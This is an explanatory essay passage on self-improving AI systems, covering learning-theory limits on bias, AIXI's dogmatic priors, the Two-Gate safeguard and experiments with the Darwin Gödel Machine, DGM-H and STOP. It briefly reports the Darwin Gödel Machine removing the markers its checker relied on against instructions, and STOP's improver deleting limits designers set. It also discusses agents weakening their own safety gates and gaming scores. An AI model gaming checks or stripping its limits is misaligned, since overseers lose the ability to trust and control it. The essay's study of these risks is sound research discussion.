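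This disagreement came up again in *Science* in 1960. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that with automatic programming, designers may not effectively understand many of the stages by which a machine reaches its conclusions. The computer scientist Arthur Samuel replied that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own or derive from them by rules the programmer specified.

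Samuel's claim about where a machine's behaviour comes from is compatible with Wiener's claim about what designers understand. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers its checker relied on, although Zhang and colleagues had told it not to. It was still following a process they had set up.

### People also start with given rules

Samuel thought people were different from machines. He wrote that anyone who believed a machine could do more than follow its instructions must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. Turing was less sure of the contrast. He asked who could be certain that their original work was not just the growth of a seed that teaching had planted in them.

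Strawson's argument puts people in the same position as machines, since nobody chooses the principles they start with. Some philosophers reject his conclusion about responsibility. Robert Hartman points out in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* that common-sense ideas about responsibility partly support and partly contradict the requirement that people create themselves. But even if responsibility does not require self-creation, self-creation may still be impossible.

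If being "free of priors" means depending on no rule that was already in place, then no person or machine is free of them, so this is not a special weakness of machines. The standard also does not distinguish a system that has rewritten nearly all of itself from one that cannot change at all, although the two may differ greatly in what they can become.

Compatibilists, who think people can be responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do, similarly object that Strawson's notion of true responsibility applies to nothing real and so is not worth considering. Strawson agrees that it applies to nothing real, but thinks it is worth considering because it is what most people mean by responsibility. The regress argument is useful in a similar way, because it refutes any literal claim to have built a system that relies on no rule it was given. But it is a poor guide to how far a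 system can move from its starting point.

People can move far from the beliefs they started with. Yudkowsky observes that religious people who lose their faith do so using abilities and standards they already had as believers, not by emptying their minds and reconsidering everything from scratch. While they still believe, they notice that nobody is answering their prayers, or that the story of creation does not make sense even on its own terms.

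## The argument that learning without a bias is impossible

When a coding agent keeps an edit because it raised the score on 50 tasks, the agent assumes that the edit will also help on unseen tasks. According to a mathematical argument from learning theory, data alone can never justify that assumption.

*The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (Mitchell, 1980) gave the argument its classic form. It defined a bias as any basis for choosing between generalisations "other than strict consistency with the instances" (quoted in a 1995 survey by Gordon and Desjardins). A learner with no bias would keep every generalisation that fits its data. For any new case, half of those generalisations give one answer and half give the other, so the learner has no basis for choosing between them.

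### Eight kinds of edit

Suppose the agent describes each possible edit by three yes-or-no features: whether it shortens the code, adds a tool or changes the prompt. That makes eight kinds of edit. The agent has tried five of them:

| Shortens code | Adds tool | Changes prompt | Did it help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no |
| no | no | yes | no |
| no | yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | yes | yes |
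| yes | no | no | no |

It has not yet tried shortening the code and changing the prompt (A), shortening the code and adding a tool (B), or doing all three (C). The obvious guess is that an edit helps if it adds a tool (the "tool rule"). Two other rules fit the five results equally well. Under the "narrow rule", an edit helps if it adds a tool without shortening the code. The "contrary rule" agrees with the tool rule on the five kinds of edit already tried and reverses it on the other three.

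The truth about A, B and C could take eight forms. The last three columns give the number of correct predictions out of three:

| A helps | B helps | C helps | Tool rule | Narrow rule | Contrary rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| no | no | yes | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| no | yes | no | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| no | yes | yes | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| yes | no | no | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| yes | no | yes | 1 | 1 | 2 |
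| yes | yes | no | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| yes | yes | yes | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Average** | | | **1.5** | **1.5** | **1.5** |

Any other set of predictions would also average 1.5, because it would be right about each untried kind in four of the eight rows. David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem of 1996 generalises the example. Every learner is right about unseen examples half the time when its results are averaged over all possible ways of sorting examples into two classes.

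Wolpert also applied the theorem to methods of choosing between learners. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) describes two scientists who choose from the same fixed set of algorithms in different ways. Each way of choosing is itself a learning algorithm, so the theorem gives no reason in advance to prefer one scientist's conclusions. On Wolpert's view, picking the algorithm that does best on held-out data therefore has no more formal justification than picking the one that does worst. The same would apply to a self-improving system that keeps whichever version scores higher on a test set. For tasks outside that set, this rule would be no better founded than keeping the version that scores lower.

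### Why the average may not matter

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, object that taking this average assumes the conclusion. Giving all eight rows equal weight means each untried edit has an even chance of helping, whatever happened with the other five. Nobody could learn anything in such a world, so it is unsurprising that all learners do equally badly there.

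Wolpert had anticipated the objection. He replied that other weightings are possible, but as many favour one algorithm as favour its rival, so anyone who uses an algorithm must show that the real weighting favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this only replaces the assumption of an even weighting of worlds with one of an even weighting of weightings, and that Wolpert has justified neither.

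They defend a weaker result that needs no weighting. Any algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another such algorithm does well. A 1963 proof by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows how to construct such a situation. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence from the earlier bits, we can build a sequence by making each bit the opposite of what the program predicts. The program is wrong about every bit, but a second program that contains a copy of the first and flips its answers is always right.

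This construction also defeats a system that rewrites itself, because an opponent could run the entire system, including its rewrites, and write down the opposite of each prediction. Self-improvement therefore cannot produce a learner that succeeds everywhere.

That still leaves plenty of room to improve. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite results by Gordon Belot on prediction problems that have no best algorithm, because for every algorithm there is another that does well in all the same situations and in some others.

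### One bias for nearly everything

If no learner can succeed on every problem, its success depends on which problems actually occur. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that real problems share a great deal of structure, so one broad bias towards simplicity can work for almost all of them.

Goldblum and colleagues measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A million zeros has a very short program, while a list of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the list itself. At most one random string in 512 has a program that is ten or more bits shorter than the string. Wolpert's average is therefore almost entirely an average over patternless data. Real data are different. For most of the datasets they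 tried, Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels to well below the size that random labels would need.

They then tested whether a bias designed for one domain helps in another. They took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and trained a small image-recognition network on the images. The network's design assumes that neighbouring pixels are related, which is false for such tables. It still predicted well, and its bias towards simple solutions accounted for nearly all of its success.

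Language models have the same bias toward simplicity. GPT-3 (2020) gave exponentially lower probability to number sequences that needed longer formulas. Untrained GPT-2 models, whose weights were random, also produced simple sequences far more often than complex ones, and training strengthened this bias.

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that software could take over much of the model selection that experts now do. They calculate that if a program tested 100 million models on 20,000 held-out examples and picked the one with the highest score, that score would almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of the model's true accuracy. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of models. This supports the hope that self-improving systems can outgrow their designers' specialised choices, and it fits the history that Sutton and Clune tell.

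It does not remove bias, though. An untrained network's preference for simple patterns comes from its architecture and from how people set its initial weights, both of which are design choices. Goldblum and colleagues also note that transformers, the networks behind most language models, do a limited amount of computation per input and so cannot carry out many simple algorithms. Researchers had also chosen to collect the datasets used in their study, presumably often because they expected to find a pattern.

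Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that machine learning depends on any general assumption about the world. They describe most standard algorithms as taking two inputs, the data and a model that expresses what the user assumes about the problem. A Bayesian algorithm, for example, gives no output until someone supplies a prior. One can then prove that the algorithm does as well as possible given that model, but the choice of model needs a separate justification specific to the problem. On this view, the question for a self-improving system is whether it can come to supply the model itself.

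### A prior that covers every program

A designer might hope to avoid the choice by starting with a prior that includes every possibility. Ray Solomonoff proposed one in 1964. It considers every program that could have produced the data and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

Here x is the data so far and |p| is the length of program p in bits. A 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit program about one in a million. To predict the next bit, the method compares the total weight of the programs that continue with 0 and with 1. Every pattern that a computer can generate has a program that produces it, so no such pattern starts with a probability of zero. No computer can calculate M exactly, so Solomonoff's prior is an ideal to compare real systems with.

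Yet someone still has to choose the language the programs are written in. Pi is simpler in a language with a built-in command for its digits than in one without. Formally, this means choosing a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Theorists call the chosen machine the reference machine.

The invariance theorem limits how much the choice matters. Let K_U(x) be the length of the shortest program for x on machine U, and K_V(x) the same on machine V. Then

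K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

where c is the length of a translator that lets U run V's programs. The constant c depends on the two machines but not on x. If the translator takes 1,000 bits, the machines may disagree completely about which 50-bit strings are simple, but they will nearly agree about strings whose shortest programs run to millions of bits.

This makes the choice of reference machine nearly harmless for prediction. When a sequence follows a computable rule, the total number of wrong predictions the method makes is at most a constant multiple of the rule's Kolmogorov complexity. Changing the reference machine therefore adds at most a fixed number of errors to that limit, however long the sequence is. If a designer chooses an odd language, the method may make more mistakes early on, but it eventually corrects for the choice as it sees more data. The guarantee is weak for a short-lived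 system, because one that makes only 500 predictions could get them all wrong without exceeding the limit.

### Why an agent may never correct its prior

A predictor observes what comes next even when its prediction is wrong, but an agent observes only the results of the actions it takes, and its prior influences which actions those are.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much the choice of prior matters for AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI gives every computable environment a weight under a universal prior and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Researchers had hoped that it would learn to act well in any such environment.

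Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior". They pick any computable policy, even a bad one, and give a large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy. If the agent ever departs from it, the reward is zero for ever. The prior still gives some weight to every other environment, so it counts as universal.

An agent that follows the policy sees what it would see without the trap, so its experience gives it no evidence against the trap. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the designer sets ε, the parameter that controls the prior, to 0.1. The agent's probability for the trap then stays at 1/(1 + ε), or about 91%. Departing from the policy has an expected reward of at most about 0.09, because the agent gives itself a 9% chance of avoiding the trap and the maximum reward is 1. The agent will therefore follow any policy that it expects to earn more than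 0.1.

Leike and Hutter apply this to an agent that earns a point for every bit it predicts correctly. If the favoured policy gets only every third bit right, the agent earns a third of the points forever, although random guessing would earn half. It fails because it plans ahead and expects that trying something else would reduce its future reward. An agent that maximises only its next reward ignores such later losses, and AIXI with a horizon of one step succeeds at prediction.

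The invariance theorem does not help here, because two reference machines can be close in one direction and still produce agents that behave completely differently. With ε at 0.1, the translator that lets the bad machine run the good machine's programs is only about four bits long. A second construction, the indifference prior, makes all actions look equally good to an agent with a finite life. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a third, the Gödel prior, which stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computing resources, from acting at all.

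Nobody would choose such priors on purpose, and Leike and Hutter call the machines behind them unnatural, but nobody has defined a natural machine. One attempt was to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, but no stable weighting exists. If we instead require short translators to and from some standard machine, we still have to choose that machine.

Exploration is a partial remedy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the best possible for any reference machine. But BayesExp has to try actions that the agent itself expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also satisfy the guarantee by entering a real trap, where the best available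 performance is poor and easy to achieve.

Self-improving systems learn only about the edits they try, so a system whose prior treats some part of its code as too risky to touch may never find out otherwise. Unlike AIXI, real coding agents can test an edit on a copy and go back to the old version if it fails. Leike and Hutter note that Bayesian agents learn to act optimally in a class of environments where no mistake is permanent, provided they look far enough ahead. The Darwin Gödel Machine explores by keeping lower-scoring versions in an archive, and a sandbox limits the harm if those versions fail. Edits that affect the outside world or the system's ability to roll back are harder to explore safely.

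### When self-modification outruns the data

Solomonoff's prior and AIXI are fixed methods. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, ask what happens to the guarantees of learning theory when the learner can change itself. They distinguish five kinds of self-modification:

| Kind | What changes | Example in a coding agent | Effect on what it can learn |
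|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Update rules and schedules | Testing and repairing code instead of writing it in one pass | None, unless the change alters which predictors are available |
| Representational | The set of available predictors | Adding a memory or code templates | Enlarges the set |
| Architectural | How information flows between parts | Adding a planner or verifier | Depends on which predictors the new layout allows |
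| Substrate | The computing model and memory | Changing the sandbox that runs the code | Matters if it changes what is computable or available |
| Metacognitive | How the system selects and approves edits | Revising which edits are worth trying | Filters the other changes |

The agent in their model adopts an edit if it can prove that the edit raises its utility immediately. This agent is more short-sighted than the Gödel machine, which compares the whole remaining futures of the current and edited programs.

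They want to preserve a guarantee called distribution-free learnability. A set of predictors has this property if, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some fixed number of examples is enough to find a predictor almost as good as the best in the set, whatever process generates the examples. A classic theorem links this property to the set's capacity, measured by its VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), which is the largest number of inputs that the set can label in every possible way. In the example of the eight kinds of edit, a learner that allows all eight labellings of A, B and C can fit any outcome for those three, so it can't use A's label to predict the label of B or C.

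A self-modifying agent's policy-reachable family contains every predictor in every set that the agent could reach by following its own rule for accepting edits. Wang and colleagues prove that self-modification preserves distribution-free learnability if and only if this family has a finite VC dimension. The usual guarantees then apply to the whole family at once, whereas if the dimension is infinite, no fixed number of examples is enough for every case.

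Limiting capacity at each stage would not be enough. An agent that holds only one predictor at a time has zero capacity at every stage, but if its edits could lead it to any predictor, depending on the data, the family of predictors it can reach has unlimited capacity.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a learner that sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. The learner can switch to a different optimisation method, which changes how it searches for a good polynomial but not which polynomials are available, or it can raise the degree by one, which enlarges the set. A polynomial of degree d can label any d + 1 points in every possible way, so a learner that has reached degree 9 can fit ten examples perfectly even if their labels are random. Each increase may have improved the fit, but the perfect score is no evidence that the learner has found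 a real pattern. Limiting the degree according to the number of examples would prevent this.

### The Two-Gate rule

Their proposed safeguard, the Two-Gate rule, accepts an edit only if it passes two tests:

1. The error on a separate validation set must fall by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the largest likely gap between measured and true error for any predictor in the permitted family, and τ is the real improvement required.
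2. The new set of predictors must lie inside a family whose capacity is at most K(m), a limit that depends on the number m of training examples. The designers must fix the family and the limit before anyone looks at the validation data.

Suppose ε is 3 percentage points and τ is 2, so the measured error must fall by at least 8 points. If it falls from 40% to 32%, the old version's true error is at least 37% and the new version's is at most 35%, so the edit lowers the true error by at least 2 points. With high probability, every accepted edit lowers the true error by at least that much, even when the agent keeps reusing the same validation set.

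The rule also restricts how long self-improvement can continue. If the first version has a true error of 40% and the best predictor in the permitted family has an error of 10%, the agent can make at most 15 accepted edits that each lower the error by 2 points. Going beyond that family requires a higher limit, and so more data.

All this assumes that the agent cannot weaken the gates. Wang and colleagues warn that an agent seeking higher utility may have a reason to weaken them, and that anything guarding the gates would need guarding too, and so on. They suggest making the gates unchangeable, enforcing them from outside, or allowing only edits to them that provably keep the capacity limit, but they do not claim to have solved this regress.

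### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes that all examples are drawn independently from one unchanging source. But self-improving agents often choose their own tasks, learn from the results of their own actions, and change the conditions in which they later work. Wang and colleagues accept that such cases need different mathematics. They also mostly analyze one kind of edit at a time, and they count the examples a learner needs but not the computing time.

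Their proof that self-modification can destroy learnability also assumes a utility function that rewards extra capacity for its own sake. An agent whose utility depends only on its scores could still cross the boundary if nothing prevents it, but they do not prove that it would.

The most important limitation is that the guarantee covers the worst case, so it must hold for every possible source of data, including the patternless ones that dominate Wolpert's average. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern neural networks often do much better than worst-case theory predicts. They reply that a fixed large model may generalise well, but a learner that keeps adding capacity on limited evidence could eventually lose any general guarantee.

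A preference for simplicity offers a different kind of guarantee, without a capacity limit. Goldblum and colleagues use a bound of this form, where K is the length in bits of the learner's final predictor, n is the number of examples and δ is the chance that the bound fails:

true error ≤ measured error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With δ at 1%, a 1,000-bit predictor tested on 20,000 examples has a true error at most about 13 percentage points above its measured error. With a million examples, the gap shrinks to about 2 points. With only 50, the formula gives no guarantee. The learner may consider predictors of any length, so the capacity of its reachable family can be infinite. But no fixed number of examples is guaranteed to always be enough, and the learner needs more evidence for more complicated conclusions.

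This weakens the argument for a hard limit on capacity, but not the argument that learning requires a bias. The formula is valid only if the learner chooses how to measure length before it sees the data, which again means choosing a language.

### Replacing one bias with another

None of these results shows that a system must keep the particular bias its designers gave it. Concluding that it must would be like reasoning that because everyone has a mother, one woman is everyone's mother. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report that the philosopher Elliott Sober found the same mistake in David Hume's argument about induction. Sober argued that every inductive inference needs some assumption, but that Hume wrongly concluded they all need the same one.

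Soon after Mitchell's paper, researchers were designing systems that change their own bias. A program with a fixed language for describing concepts cannot learn a concept that the language cannot express. To address this, Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, proposed a framework in which the program extends the language itself, using several sources of knowledge to suggest plausible extensions. Gordon and Desjardins later described changing a bias as a search through possible biases. Such a search needs its own bias, for example about which extensions to try first, but this second bias may be much broader than the one it replaces.

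Evidence can also make a starting bias irrelevant. In the earlier example, a real improvement raises the score nine times in ten and a useless edit does so three times in ten. If an edit raises the score in nine of ten independent tests, a programmer who began with a 50% probability that the edit was a real improvement ends at 99.96%. A programmer who began at 1% ends at 96.6% and would now make the same decision.

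A designer's bias can fade in this way if three conditions hold: the bias rules nothing out completely, the system keeps collecting evidence that could contradict it, and that evidence comes from outside the system. The third condition matters because a model that trains only on its own output may learn nothing new about the world. The dogmatic prior fails the second condition, and a foundation model's inherited habits might too, if they determine which edits an agent ever proposes.

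Wang and colleagues' last suggestion for protecting the gates shows how replacement could work in practice. An agent that may edit its gates only in ways that provably keep the capacity limit could, over time, rewrite all the gate code its designers wrote. It would still need some kind of limit to keep the guarantee, but the agent would have written the code that enforces it.

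## The view that freedom is a matter of degree

Some researchers extend the point about an agent's gates to self-improving systems in general. They think any such system will always have a part it cannot change, but that this part can keep getting smaller.

The November 2026 version of *Hyperagents* states this view most clearly. In an appendix, the team sets out what the system can and cannot edit, and concedes that "Every implemented system has some fixed boundary", such as its hardware, execution environment or objective. The team suggests moving the boundary outwards in later work, starting with the selection rule and the evaluator and eventually reaching the hardware. On this view, something is fixed at any given time, but no particular component has to be fixed forever.

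This is more cautious than the main text of the same paper, where the team claims that the system "is not constrained by its initial implementation" because it can rewrite its own improvement procedure. The team's experiments give some idea of how useful that ability is.

### The step the Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit

The Hyperagents system extends the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents from an archive write modified copies of themselves. Over 80 rounds, Zhang and colleagues saw the best score rise from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages. The gains were smaller when the first agent made all the edits or when each new version replaced the last.

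Two parts of the loop were out of the agents' reach. One was the rule for choosing parents. *Hyperagents* uses a similar rule, which gives each agent a weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − midpoint))) × 1 / (1 + children)

The midpoint is the average of the three best scores in the archive, and "children" counts the agent's working offspring. An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its weight. If the archive holds three agents that score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and none has children, their chances are 49%, 33% and 18%. Once the best agent has four children, its chance falls to 16%, below the worst agent's 29%. People chose this balance between exploiting good agents and trying neglected ones.

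The other fixed part was a step that determined what each parent agent worked on. A foundation model received a handwritten prompt with the agent's code, its log and solution for one task, the test results, and the private tests, which the agent never saw during the task. The model had to propose one improvement that would help with coding in general and write it as a request to a software engineer. The parent agent then carried out the request.

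This step suits coding agents, because an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing itself. The same does not hold for other tasks. For example, an agent that learned to write better poetry would not necessarily get better at changing its own code.

### Making the improvement procedure editable

A second program that improved the instruction step would itself be fixed. *Hyperagents* avoids this by combining two agents in one program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent, which is the improvement procedure, can edit any part of the program, including itself. In the resulting system, DGM-H, the initial meta agent has a one-line prompt telling it to modify any part of the code. It also has access to earlier results and the number of rounds left.

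The team tested DGM-H on two tasks besides coding. In paper review, an agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robotics, an agent writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot while it learns to move. Agents practised on rewards for walking, and the final test was to write one that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The team ran each method five times for 100 rounds and reported median scores on test tasks:

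| Method | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine as published | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, instruction step rewritten by hand for these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| DGM-H, first meta agent makes every edit | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| DGM-H without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| DGM-H | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Existing human-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

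Part of the rise from 0.0 to 0.710 came from learning how to submit an answer rather than how to judge papers. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were not in the required format. Compared with a later version that accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time, the improvement is about 22 percentage points.

DGM-H scored significantly higher than the published Darwin Gödel Machine and both versions of DGM-H with a part removed. Its lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine with a hand-rewritten instruction step was not significant. That result is weak evidence either way, because with only five runs per method, the statistical test can reach the usual 5% threshold only if one method wins every pairing. The two systems also differed in kind on the robotics task, where DGM-H almost always found rewards that made the robot jump, while the hand-customised system often found rewards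 that only made it stand tall.

In coding, the editable procedure brought no clear advantage. DGM-H raised its score on the full Polyglot benchmark from 0.084 to 0.267, while the Darwin Gödel Machine went from 0.142 to 0.307 with the same foundation models and number of rounds. Together, the results suggest that a system can write an improvement procedure about as good as one that people tailor to the task. This saves people that work, but is not yet evidence that the system can get further than they could.

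### Carrying an improvement procedure to a new task

If DGM-H had become better at improving agents, its meta agent should also help on a task it had never seen. The team tested this on grading solutions to Olympiad-level maths problems, where an agent must give the same marks as human experts.

They took one agent from each of the five earlier runs on paper review and robotics. To isolate its skill at improving others, they stopped the meta agent from changing itself and gave it 50 rounds to produce better task agents. They measured the gain in test score from the first task agent to the best one it produced, with the choice of "best" based on separate validation problems. They also transferred each half of the program separately:

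| What the team transferred | Gain in each of five runs | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither half | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.000 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.620 |
| Both halves | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.630 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. This is the strongest result in the paper, because the meta agent had developed on unrelated tasks and the effect appeared in every run. But the starting agent again scored zero because of its output format, so some of the gain may have come from the meta agent having learned to check for such failures.

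The meta agents had also acquired more general habits. They recorded scores across rounds and planned bolder changes when many rounds remained. They kept notes on what had worked, although nobody had told the system to do so. In one run, the notes recorded that version 55 judged papers accurately but too harshly, and that version 66 had overcorrected and accepted 94% of them. The next edit set explicit grounds for rejection.

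In a longer experiment, the meta agent could keep changing itself for 200 rounds. Runs that began with a transferred agent reached 0.640 on maths grading, and runs that began with the original simple agent reached 0.610, a difference that was not significant. A poor starting procedure that could not change had left the system near zero after 50 rounds, but the simple agent, which could change, nearly caught up with the transferred one. The designer's choice of starting procedure seems to have lost most of its influence here once the system could revise it, although both sets of runs used the same foundation models, tasks and evaluator.

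Improvement levelled off within a few hundred rounds. The team thinks this may be because the tasks and evaluator were fixed, and says the results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

### Letting the system choose the parents

The main experiments used the handwritten rule for choosing parents. In a separate test, also with five runs per method, the team started DGM-H with random selection and let it rewrite the rule. The scores are averages over paper review and robotics:

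| Selection rule | Median score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random throughout | 0.428 | 0.407–0.432 |
| Random at first, then rewritten by the system | 0.491 | 0.387–0.512 |
| Handwritten | 0.532 | 0.384–0.586 |

None of the differences is significant, so the order of the three rules may be due to chance. What the system wrote is more informative. Within the first few rounds of every run, it produced a version of the "upper confidence bound", a standard formula for bandit problems, in which a gambler must choose between slot machines with unknown payouts:

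priority = score + c × √(ln(total children + 1) / (children + 1))

The second term raises the priority of agents that have produced few children, and c controls the size of the increase. Suppose c is 0.2 and the archive has produced 20 children in total. An agent that scores 0.6 and has eight children gets a priority of about 0.72, and an untried agent that scores 0.4 gets about 0.75, so the untried agent goes first. Later versions added other familiar techniques, including one that increased exploration when progress stalled.

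The system replaced its designers' random rule with a better-informed one, but it assembled the replacement from published methods. The team suspects that the new rules did not beat the handwritten one because their added complexity made them oversensitive.

Making the rule editable also forced the team to fix something new, which is a practical example of the regress argument. Every agent in the archive could carry its own version of the selection rule, so the team had to decide whose version would apply. They chose the most recently added agent's version, whatever that agent's score.

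### Where six systems draw the boundary

DGM-H was not the first system with an editable improvement procedure. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with an "improver", a short program that asks a language model for better versions of some code and returns the one with the highest score. They then ran the improver on its own code. A good improver is one that produces good solutions, so they scored each improver I by its average result over a set of tasks:

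meta-utility of I = average of u(I(u, s, L))

Here s is a first solution to a task, u is the task's scoring function and L is the language model. With GPT-4 as L, the improver invented or rediscovered strategies such as genetic algorithms and simulated annealing. A version that had improved itself on one puzzle, which was to find a hidden rule in noisy strings of bits, also beat the original improver on five other tasks. The gain ranged from 1.5 percentage points on an assignment problem to 54 points on a logic problem called 3-SAT.

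STOP also shows designers narrowing what a system can change. Zelikman and colleagues first put limits on the number of model calls in the improver's prompt, but later versions of the improver deleted them. The team then moved the limits into the scoring function and its description, which the improver could read but not edit.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025), a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, changes how the loop chooses parents. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that the machine rates an agent by the results of its whole clade, or line of descendants, so an average agent with successful descendants can rank above a high scorer whose line has failed. The loop picks parents by Thompson sampling, randomly drawing a plausible success rate for each clade and choosing the highest. The machine's designers proved that, under certain assumptions, perfect knowledge of each clade's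 potential would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. The agents cannot change how the loop chooses parents.

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, edits programs that solve a user's problem, not its own code. The user describes the problem and supplies a first program and a scoring function. The system cannot modify the scoring function, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026). Language models then propose changes, and only the top-ranked correct programs go back into the database, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes that the models do not train on the problem. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a mode in which the evolved programs are themselves search strategies, so AlphaEvolve can improve those strategies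 while its own search procedure stays the same.

| System | What it can change during a run | What people fix |
|---|---|---|
| STOP | The improver, including how it picks the best candidate | Language model, tasks, scoring of improvers, number of rounds |
| Gödel Agent | Its way of solving tasks and its improvement procedure, including whether to keep a change | Goal, scoring function, environment, weights of the foundation models |
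| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent's prompts, tools and workflow | Instruction step, foundation model, benchmark, archive, choice of parents |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The coding agent's code | Coding tasks, rating by descendants, choice of parents |
| AlphaEvolve | Candidate programs for a user's problem | Problem, scoring function, weights of the language models, evolutionary loop |
| DGM-H | The task agent and meta agent, including prompts, tools, memory and control flow | Evaluator, tasks, foundation model, number of rounds, time limit per round, choice of parents (except in one test) |

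The name "a matter of degree" is slightly misleading, because these systems do not fall on a single scale of freedom. Gödel Agent, which came out in 2024, can rewrite the code that decides whether to keep a change, which DGM-H could not do in its main experiments two years later. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* mentions Dream-RSI, whose limits on self-editing are roughly the opposite of DGM-H's. Dream-RSI improves its exploration policy by replaying past discoveries but leaves its coding agent unchanged. DGM-H and Dream-RSI can each edit something the other cannot, so calling one of them freer requires a judgement about which components matter most.

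People have also made all the large changes to the boundary so far. The instruction step was fixed in the Darwin Gödel Machine, and its designers opened that step to editing when they built the next system. Some components in the right-hand column are there by choice. The Hyperagents team kept the evaluator and tasks fixed for safety, to prevent the system from gaming its scores, and to keep runs comparable.

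Even a component that is fixed during a run may change between runs. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* compares work with AlphaEvolve to ordinary science, in which many details of an experiment become clear only after the first results. A user who sees that the system is favoring results that scored well by luck can rewrite the scoring function and start again. The system's limits may therefore be flexible over a whole project, though a person, rather than the system, changes them.

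### Who controls the learning

In *Position*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) examine who makes the decisions about learning, which may be a better measure of control than the number of files a system can edit. They divide these decisions into three kinds: assessing one's own abilities and the task, planning what to learn and how, and evaluating whether the plan worked. An athlete taking up a new sport makes all three, and might notice poor agility, schedule drills, and hire a coach when practice alone stops helping.

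They criticize most self-improving agents for leaving these decisions to "fixed, human-designed loops" that operate from outside the agent. They expect such loops to fail when the domain changes, since a method that learns from correct answers to reasoning problems may be useless for motor skills. They also expect failure when the agent outgrows the method. For instance, a loop that relies on self-checking stops working if the agent's ability to produce solutions improves faster than its ability to check them.

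Case studies supporting this view show that control can shift from designers to the system one part at a time. In STaR, a language model trains on its own reasoning whenever it reaches the right answer, but people choose the problems and the training method. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game *Minecraft*, picks its next task based on what it can already do, and it outperformed a version that followed an expert's curriculum. However, it still learns every new skill by the same fixed method.

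This criticism applies only partly to DGM-H. The published Darwin Gödel Machine failed outside coding, as Liu and van der Schaar would predict for a loop designed around one domain. Making the improvement procedure editable largely solved the problem. DGM-H also built tools to evaluate its own progress. But it could not choose its tasks or alter the scores that determined which agents became parents, so people still made the main decisions about what it should learn and what counted as success.

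Liu and van der Schaar reply to the regress argument by accepting that people set up every agent, but they think the origin of a process matters less than who controls it during learning. By this standard, the notes that DGM-H decided to keep belong to the agent, even though people wrote the program that led to them. The standard works well for describing control, but it leaves open whether an agent in control of its learning would still end up where its designers' choices led. Liu and van der Schaar also want agents to share decisions with people, partly because an agent that develops unsupervised may acquire unsafe behaviour or learn to exploit its rewards.

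### Four points of dispute

Supporters of all three views can accept the results for DGM-H. Those who think self-rewriting frees a system can cite the transferred meta agent, and those who think some built-in assumption must always remain can cite the right-hand column of the table. They disagree about what would happen if designers let the system modify the rest, specifically four components.

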